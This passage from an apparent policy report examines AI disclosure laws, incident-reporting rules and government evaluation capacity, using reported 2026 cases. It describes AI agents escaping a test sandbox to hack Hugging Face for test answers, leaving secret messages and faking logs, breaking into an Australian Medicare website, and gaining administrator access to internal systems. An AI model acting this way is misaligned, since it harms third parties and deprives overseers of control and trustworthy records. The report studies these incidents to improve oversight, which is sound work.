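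Disclosure duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Lawyers already advise firms to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because a document showing that the company knew about a fault can decide a lawsuit. If a company has to report every assessment, its managers may commission fewer. SB 53 also penalises companies that break their own frameworks, which gives them an incentive to make promises too vague to break.

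Casper and colleagues propose requiring specific documents and letting courts compare them with those of other developers. A company that had skipped a test used by all its competitors would have to explain why. They expect this to reward careful companies and gradually raise standards. It could work for established tests, but it would be less effective against a new danger that no company had thought to test for. Companies might also all settle on the same modest standard.

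A regulator can reduce these problems by requiring every developer to report a few specific facts in the same form. For example, a company might have to state how long outside testers had access to the model, which safeguards were switched off during the tests and whether the testers could publish unfavourable findings. Developers can provide these facts with little effort, and would find it hard to replace them with general statements. The facts would also help readers judge the rest of the report.

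### Trade secrets

Developers reasonably worry that competitors or attackers will study their reports. Both state laws let them remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify what they remove, as far as they can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years.

These exceptions answer most of the objection, but they also let the company decide what counts as secret. A developer might remove an embarrassing test result and call it commercially sensitive. The five-year rule preserves the evidence for a later investigation, but neither law provides for routine checks of redactions. A regulator could inspect a random sample of unredacted documents each year. This would cost little, and companies would know they might have to defend any redaction.

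### Whether disclosure leads to heavier rules

Some companies fear that governments will use their reports to justify stricter regulation or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen and can harm the industry. But they argue that if officials decide to regulate after reading the reports, the cause is the information in them, not the duty to report. They also argue that a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

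This is a good reply if officials interpret the reports correctly, but they may not. One alarming result attracts more attention than many reassuring ones, and a company that tests thoroughly will report more problems than a careless one. Legislators could then punish the most honest developer. Officials can partly correct for this by considering how hard a company looked for problems when they judge its results, but they need to understand the tests to do so.

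The objection is also weaker if evidence can lead to lighter rules. Under an option-preserving policy, several years of reassuring reports would be a reason to reduce the duties, just as alarming reports would be a reason to increase them. SB 53 allows lawmakers to narrow its scope after the yearly reviews, but it doesn't expire if they do nothing. Companies would have less reason to fear disclosure if the legislature had to vote every few years on whether the reports had been useful enough to continue.

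## Mandatory incident reporting

Mandatory incident reporting requires AI developers to tell an authority when one of their systems causes harm or, under broader rules, nearly does. These reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, which the disclosure duties in the previous section may miss because they mostly cover what a company plans, tests and expects.

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses "incident" for any event that did or could have caused harm. This section uses "incident" only for events that caused harm and "near miss" for those that could have but did not, because most current laws make this distinction. Illinois has joined the European Union, California and New York in adopting reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Events in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of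 these rules.

### How a report becomes a lesson

A reporting system has seven parts, and a weakness in one can waste the effort that goes into the others.

| Part | What lawmakers decide | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Which incidents and near misses count | The definition covers only disasters that everyone would hear about anyway |
| Duty holder | Whether the developer, the user or the victim must report | The people who see the problem have no duty to report it |
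| Deadline | How soon the report is due, and when the clock starts | The clock starts at discovery, and nobody looks |
| Recipient | Which authority receives the report | The report goes to an unwatched inbox or the wrong country |
| Analysis | Who looks for causes and patterns | Reports pile up unread |
| Feedback | Who tells companies what to change | One company repairs a fault that its competitors still have |
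| Publication | What outsiders can read | Independent experts cannot check the official conclusions |

Deadlines involve a trade-off, since a company that reports within hours will know less than one that reports after a month. Where a fast deadline would get in the way of repairs, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the company first send a simple notice that something has happened, then give a full account once it has dealt with the problem.

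### Near misses and missing denominators

Near misses provide most of the early information because they are more common than disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type of failure averages 50 near misses a year and one disaster every two years. If these events occur independently and at a steady rate, a given year has a 61% chance of passing without a disaster. An authority that collects only disaster reports would receive none that year and might conclude that there is no problem. If it also collected near-miss reports, and companies reported just one in ten, the chance of receiving no reports in a year would be below 1%.

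Near-miss reporting works only if near misses and disasters have similar causes. An AI agent that breaks into a statistics website shows an ability and a tendency that could do more damage elsewhere. But there may be no comparable warning before someone uses a model to design a biological weapon, so near-miss reports are a better guide to some severe risks than to others.

Raw counts can mislead in either direction. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, states that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI review covered "billions" of agent runs. If the 80 cases came from two billion runs, the rate would be one in 25 million. That rate would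 be too reassuring, because many runs may have given the agent no opportunity to escape and the review may have missed cases.

To compare incident rates across companies, a regulator needs to know how much each company's systems were used, such as the number of hours that agents ran with access to outside systems, and roughly what share of incidents each company detects. Suppose company A reports 40 incidents in 10 million such hours and company B reports 10 in 1 million. A's reported rate is lower, at 4 incidents per million hours against B's 10, but a regulator that compared only the raw counts would investigate A. If A detects 80% of its incidents and B detects only 20%, the true rates are 5 per million hours for A and 50 for B.

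### Lessons from aviation and medical devices

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not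 cover crimes or accidents, and operators must report accidents separately. NASA's analysts look for patterns, alert people who can fix a hazard and publish examples for other pilots. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a busy year.

Mandatory reporting was less successful at first for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions since 1984. In 1986, Congress's auditors estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. In 1990, Congress extended the duty to hospitals, whose staff saw the failures. The FDA now receives more than two million reports a year, but it warns that the reports cannot show how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and the FDA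 does not know how often people use each device.

The aviation system gives people who know about a mistake a reason to report it, and lets them report to an agency that cannot punish them. The early device rules gave hospital staff no duty to report and little incentive. The comparison supports voluntary reporting only with qualifications, because airlines also have mandatory duties and NASA's figures cannot be used to measure accident rates either.

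As with devices, the developer may not be the first to know about an AI incident. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the July attack on its servers days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. A reporting duty that covers only developers would miss incidents known only to the victim. Aviation's confidentiality is harder to copy because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but so few frontier developers that even a report without a name might identify its source. A confidential channel for individual engineers could work better than one for companies.

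### What the AI rules require

New York's and Illinois's laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words as California's SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena. In Europe, the AI Act imposes a general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice sets more detailed deadlines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
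| Reportable events | Injury or death after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
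| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the event |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| In effect in July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, but the AI Office could not yet impose fines |

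California's reporting duty applies to more companies than most other provisions of SB 53. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that every frontier developer must report these incidents, but only large ones can be fined.

Three of the four categories in the American definition require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition unless it led to death or injury. Arnold and Llerena think developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the reporting mechanism would track "severe or high-risk events", but the final definition leaves out most events that are risky but not yet severe.

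California's law also requires little detail in a report. A developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The law doesn't require the developer to say how it detected the problem, whether anything similar had happened before or what it changed afterwards.

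The rules also apply mainly to companies that train the largest models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that openly available models and the agents built from them need independent incident reporting too. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it. Requiring reports from everyone who runs an open model would be impractical, but internet providers, security firms and victims could report the attacks they see.

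### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its own role on 21 July.

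Arnold and Llerena doubted that American law required OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

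In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had used every available method to complete the task. The testing exception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited damage, far less than the deaths of 50 people.

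California's emergency office agreed that the law did not apply. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR's independent report, published later that month, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This is much stronger evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had at the time of the hearing. The law still might not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because of its condition about catastrophic risk.

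Under these conditions in SB 53, a developer must decide whether its model deceived it, and what that means for future risk, before it knows whether it has to report. This is the wrong order, because officials need a report to answer those questions themselves. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Lawmakers could keep this reasonable limit and still require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers.

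The European rules worked somewhat better. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which arguably includes an attack by the model itself. But the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

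OpenAI made a public announcement soon after it connected the attack with its tests, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference to that first announcement. A duty to report near misses could have mattered more. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity had counted as a near miss and OpenAI had reported it within 15 days, the authorities would have known by mid-June at the latest, almost four weeks before the attack began on 11 July. This assumes that OpenAI understood what it was seeing. The California complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and a reporting duty helps mainly when a company notices such signs but ignores them.

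An effective reporting duty would also have produced more detail. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI stopped them and whether anything similar had happened before. METR and Redwood Research later answered some of these questions, but OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and only to 18 days of activity. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident.

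The agents had faked some of their logs, so even an honest company's records may be unreliable. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents. Developers could store these records on systems that the agents being tested cannot change.

### The Medicare breach

The second case shows the uses and limits of a reporting deadline. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

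OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of past agent activity and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said it also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency noticed the message about 36 hours after it was sent and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Documents that the government released on 23 November show that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

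| Period | Length | Cause of the delay | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | OpenAI had not noticed | Better monitoring |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had not told Australia | A reporting deadline |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning moved slowly through the government | A staffed contact point |

The whole process took 93 days, about as long as the three months for detection in the lead-time example. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, but OpenAI could have sent a short notice first. As far as is known, the flaw remained open during the investigation, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

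If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. It would have heard 24 days earlier under the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, and 26 days earlier under New York's 72-hour limit. None of these limits would have shortened the first 55 days.

No American rule seems to have required OpenAI to report the breach to anyone. Nobody was injured, and the agent got around the security of an Australian website, not OpenAI's own controls, so even the deception category fits poorly. The EU code may have covered the breach, but reports under it go to European officials, not to the website's operator. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law but plans to introduce one in 2027. A reporting rule should therefore require the developer to warn both its regulator and the victim directly. TechRadar's *'This situation is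 obviously unacceptable'* lists three other Australian bodies whose systems may have been affected, and they also needed a quick warning.

### Voluntary reports and databases

Companies and researchers have tried to fill some of these gaps without legislation. On 16 September, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare breach was apparently not among them. Under the framework, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication until the victim has repaired the flaw makes sense for security, but there is no similar reason to delay a private warning.

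Developers have also agreed to share information with one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers vulnerabilities, attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement could help a warning from one company reach the others, which United's warning did not do in 1974. But the institute found it unclear how the companies had put the agreement into practice, and outsiders cannot tell whether they used it for the incidents of 2026.

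Public databases collect AI incidents from the whole economy. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and editors, while the OECD's monitor searches the news automatically. Both can find harms that have already received attention, such as fraud with faked voices. They cannot include a near miss inside a laboratory until someone reveals it, and a rise in their totals may only mean that journalists are more interested in AI.

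The OECD has also published a common reporting framework, a set of questions about what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed. If several governments adopted it, they could compare reports, and a company could reuse most of one report for another country. But the framework doesn't oblige anyone to report, and if a law excludes the most informative events, adopting the framework would not make reporting them mandatory.

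### Liability and the incentive not to look

Companies may hide incidents if reporting them leads to punishment. In the Medicare case, Australia began to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November after an investigation that included a subpoena in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In its complaint, the state cites OpenAI's own figure of more than 80 losses of control as evidence that the company's testing endangers the public.

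No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) in a statement that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out. The attorney general accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges in the complaint that the company supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is true, it shows how little officials can learn when they have to extract information case by case. But other developers will notice that OpenAI's admission ended up in a lawsuit.

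Companies can have a strong incentive to conceal incidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company expects a report to lead to $20 million in legal costs. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that someone will find out, and it would then pay the same $20 million plus a $1 million fine. Concealment has an expected cost of $6.3 million, less than a third of the cost of reporting. To make reporting cheaper than concealment, lawmakers would have to raise the fine above about $47 million or reduce the legal cost of a prompt report below $6.3 million. California's maximum fine is far too low to change the company's incentive by itself.

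GovAI recommends trying "safe harbour" rules, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Drawing on the aviation system, a law could stop officials from using a prompt near-miss report to impose penalties. Companies would remain liable for reckless conduct and for harm to other people, including compensation to victims. This would make some cases harder to prosecute, which is a drawback when a company has been careless, but authorities would probably learn about more near misses in time to act on them.

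Like other disclosure duties, incident reporting can discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it chose to review its old records. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

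OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and perhaps the Medicare breach, but it might not cover an attack that stayed inside the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. A rule based on harm to outsiders would exclude this event, which may be among the most informative of the year because administrators can often change the controls meant to contain the agents.

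### Overload and unstaffed recipients

A wider definition produces more reports for staff to read. If an office can examine 20 reports a week and receives 25, it will have a backlog of 260 after a year. If staff read them in order, a new warning will then wait 13 weeks. Sorting reports on arrival takes much less work than examining them all, and it would let staff read serious warnings first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists this sorting among the choices that California still has to make.

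Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report the most severe events immediately and be allowed to combine less urgent ones in periodic reports. This would reduce work for both companies and government while still revealing patterns across incidents. Their proposal also gives a reason to be cautious about a short deadline for all incidents. In November, the advisers whom Governor Newsom appointed after the 2026 attacks recommended that California collect more kinds of incident report and shorten the limit for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Forty-eight hours is reasonable for a brief notice of an attack on someone else's systems, but too short for a careful explanation. If the limit applied to every near miss, the office would receive many hurried reports.

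Incident reports, like the confidential risk summaries, achieve little if they stay in a state agency with limited powers, as Arnold and Llerena point out. State emergency officials may be able to organise help after a disaster, but they are less likely to know whether an agent's escape is a sign of a weakness in every developer's sandbox. They could send such cases to technical specialists.

### What reports are worth if the risk is small

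Mandatory reporting is low-regret if its benefits in the benign state cover most of its cost. There are no reliable figures for the cost of a broad AI reporting system, so these numbers are invented. Suppose developers file 500 reports a year and each takes 40 hours of work at $150 an hour, which costs $3 million. An office of 30 people at $200,000 each adds $6 million, for a total of $9 million a year. If the reports prevent two ordinary security breaches a year that would have cost $5 million each, the system pays for itself without any benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. If they prevent only one, the system loses $4 million a year in the benign state, which makes it low-regret but not no-regret.

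The Medicare breach shows this ordinary benefit. The agent found a flaw in a government website that a human criminal might also have found. Services Australia needed the report to repair the site, however dangerous future AI systems turn out to be. Reports of sandbox escapes are similarly useful, because companies that want to sell reliable agents need to know how agents get around their instructions.

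The narrow American rules impose even less of a burden, but they produce almost no reports. None of the breakouts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 triggered California's law, SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. When a law requires a report only after a disaster, officials cannot easily tell whether companies are complying with it or ignoring it.

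In the severe state, the value of early reports depends on what people can still do with them. A broad system might reveal a pattern of escapes weeks or months before one causes lasting damage, giving developers time to strengthen their sandboxes. It would help little against a danger whose first visible sign is the catastrophe. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI development with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and would make reporting a legal duty for security reasons. But the proposed regime applies after deployment, and the agents in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were running in OpenAI's internal tests. Lawmakers who adopt such a system should therefore extend it to training and internal use.

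## Public capacity to evaluate AI systems

Public evaluation capacity is a government's ability to test AI systems itself. Without it, officials have little means of checking what companies say about their own models under disclosure laws and in incident reports. British and American government bodies test some models before release, with the developers' permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors that companies choose.

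*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus on the need for better testing among countries that regulate AI very differently, including China, the United States and the members of the European Union.

### Why it takes time to build

To test a leading model, a government needs specialists, access to the model, secure computers and good tests. It also needs legal powers if a developer refuses to cooperate. Most of these take months or years to put in place, even though a legislature can approve the money in a day.

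Specialists are scarce because AI companies want to hire the same people. IFP, an American policy institute, assumed in its cost estimates that each person would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and cost about $350,000 in total. It expects senior researchers to need more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had recruited more than 125 people but still had no head of its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December.

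Evaluators also need a version of the model with weaker safeguards than the one customers use. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it shows how well the refusals work but may not show what the model could do for someone who got around them. In May 2026, NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American testing centre, reported that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers are unlikely to hand over such a model until they trust the recipient to keep it secure. IFP says the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

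If a test's questions are public, developers may train their next model on them, deliberately or by accident, so governments need to keep some tests private. Published tests are still useful because others can find their faults. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the data company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. Britain's AI Security Institute summarises a proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold details that would help attackers or spoil the test.

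Evaluators then have to find out what a model can do at its best. This depends partly on "scaffolding", the software and tools around the model, so they try several setups. They may also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it failed because a question was flawed. IFP expects most tests to last many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for cybersecurity, where a demanding test became too easy for models within months.

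Models also keep improving while the government recruits. If a competent team takes two years to assemble and the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length will grow 64-fold before the team is ready. A government that starts hiring after a warning will therefore test very different systems from the ones that prompted the warning.

### Britain, the United States and the European Union

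The three best-known government evaluators have very different strengths.

| | Resources | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | Agreements with developers, often before release |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year, no permanent director | Voluntary agreements, sometimes with safeguards removed |
| EU AI Office | 71 people in its two enforcement units | Legal power to demand information and access |

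Britain's AI Security Institute is the best equipped, with priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and over £15 million to give in research grants. It studies how much AI systems help attackers, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether people can control systems that don't behave as intended. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the budget included £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. However, the institute relies on agreements with companies for early access, so it has to keep their goodwill.

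The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Department of Commerce made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* (2026). IFP counts about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it includes part of a temporary loan.

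IFP estimates that a limited centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. About $52 million of the $84 million would fund the centre's four main tasks, enough for roughly 150 specialists at the cost IFP assumes. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, it would spend $850 million. The administration has requested $28 million for 2027, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*), and Congress was still considering the request in June.

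Money would not solve the centre's other problems. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, asked the commerce secretary why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was only "peripherally involved" when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government therefore made these decisions largely without the evaluation capacity it had funded.

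The administration may be bringing the evaluators closer to its decisions. Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News reports that the centre's officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office. This could make the president's advisers more likely to act on a test result. But critics fear that the advisers could alter or suppress an unwelcome result, and outsiders would have trouble noticing while the centre publishes nothing. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the centre to publish at least a short summary of each evaluation by a fixed date.

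The European Union has stronger legal powers. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and enforce their duties since 2 August 2026, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that lawmakers postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027. The delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

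These powers are valuable even when nobody uses them, because a developer has more reason to cooperate with an office that could compel it. That incentive is weaker if the office has too few staff to use its powers. In early 2026, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two enforcement units at 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to around 110. The research group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

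Little public evidence so far shows how the Commission uses its powers. Forkast (2026), a news site, reports without naming a source that the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 29 August and had imposed no fines by early September. If that is right, the two units have just over two people for each developer that received a request.

### A laboratory trial that left the question open

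Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment that developers' thresholds for biological risk seem to require. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. In the group with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, these percentages correspond to about four and five people.

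So few people finished in either group that the trial could not measure the difference between them well, so its result does not show that the models gave no help. Even if AI help really doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The researchers would have needed more than 600 participants to raise that chance to 80%.

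The researchers later fitted a statistical model to the results of the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that AI help multiplied the novices' success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a drop of about a quarter and more than a doubling. Even a modest effect on each task could matter over a sequence, since an uplift of 1.4 on each of three independent tasks would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. But this estimate was made after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison the researchers had planned.

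By a rough calculation, the main result of about four completions against five is two to three times as likely if AI help makes no difference as if it doubles the completion rate. An official who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%.

Whether this changes the official's decision depends on the policy. In the earlier invented example, filters were worth having if the probability of danger was above 4%, and a halt only if it was above 60%. If the official treats a doubling as dangerous, a 30% probability still justifies the filters but not the halt, so the trial has reduced the uncertainty without changing either choice.

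The official can conclude fairly firmly that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. More than nine in ten failed to complete the sequence even with a model's help. The trial is much weaker evidence about people with some training or a determined group with more time. It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of those.

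Some of this disappointment is avoidable. According to the AI Security Institute, its French counterpart, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time and staff to decide first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with inexpensive tests and go further only if these give a signal. For the novice trial, this would mean deciding in advance how large an uplift would justify stronger safeguards, then recruiting enough people to detect it.

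### A simulated attack that models learned to finish

The AI Security Institute's cyber range gave a much clearer result. A cyber range is an imitation computer network where people or AI agents can practise attacks without affecting real systems. A full attack on this one takes 32 steps. At first, the best models completed only some of them, but within months a model completed them all.

Progress on a long chain of steps can look sudden even when the underlying improvement is gradual. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack and cannot retry, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step the success rate is 19%, and at 98% it is 52%. An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would see almost no success and then a sharp rise, but counting completed steps would show the improvement earlier.

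This makes the number of completed steps a better trigger than the first complete attack, which may come too late for measures that take a long time to prepare. For example, a government could warn hospitals and power companies when models regularly complete half the steps, and start emergency preparations when they complete three-quarters.

A policymaker could conclude from the range that models are rapidly becoming better at linking many steps of an attack without human help. That is enough to justify repairing old systems sooner and giving defenders early access to the models. But it doesn't show that a model could defeat a well-defended bank, whose security staff would notice unusual activity and respond. It also provides little evidence about how often criminals would try.

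With the range, evaluators can also test each new model on the same attack within days and compare models directly, whereas a laboratory trial with human participants may be out of date before the researchers publish it. However, once models reliably complete all 32 steps, evaluators can no longer use the range to distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one. The institute would then need a harder range with active defenders.

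### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Even a well-funded government body can't examine everything a developer does. Private auditors and researchers could do some of this work, and Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires outside audits. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. The main advantage of a legal requirement is that a company can't cancel the audit when it expects a bad result. No audit under the Illinois law appears to have been published yet, so the quality of these audits is unknown.

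An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company followed its own safety framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough requires much more expertise, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so they depend less on the companies they examine.

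In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see unreleased models and internal incidents, which an annual audit might miss. But the companies can restrict outside evaluators' access or do without them entirely, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to*.

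A company can also cut evidence from the published report, as Anthropic did with METR's. The pledges would be worth more if evaluators could publish their conclusions without the company's approval, apart from details that would help attackers.

The White House accord of 29 September is broader but also voluntary. Six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

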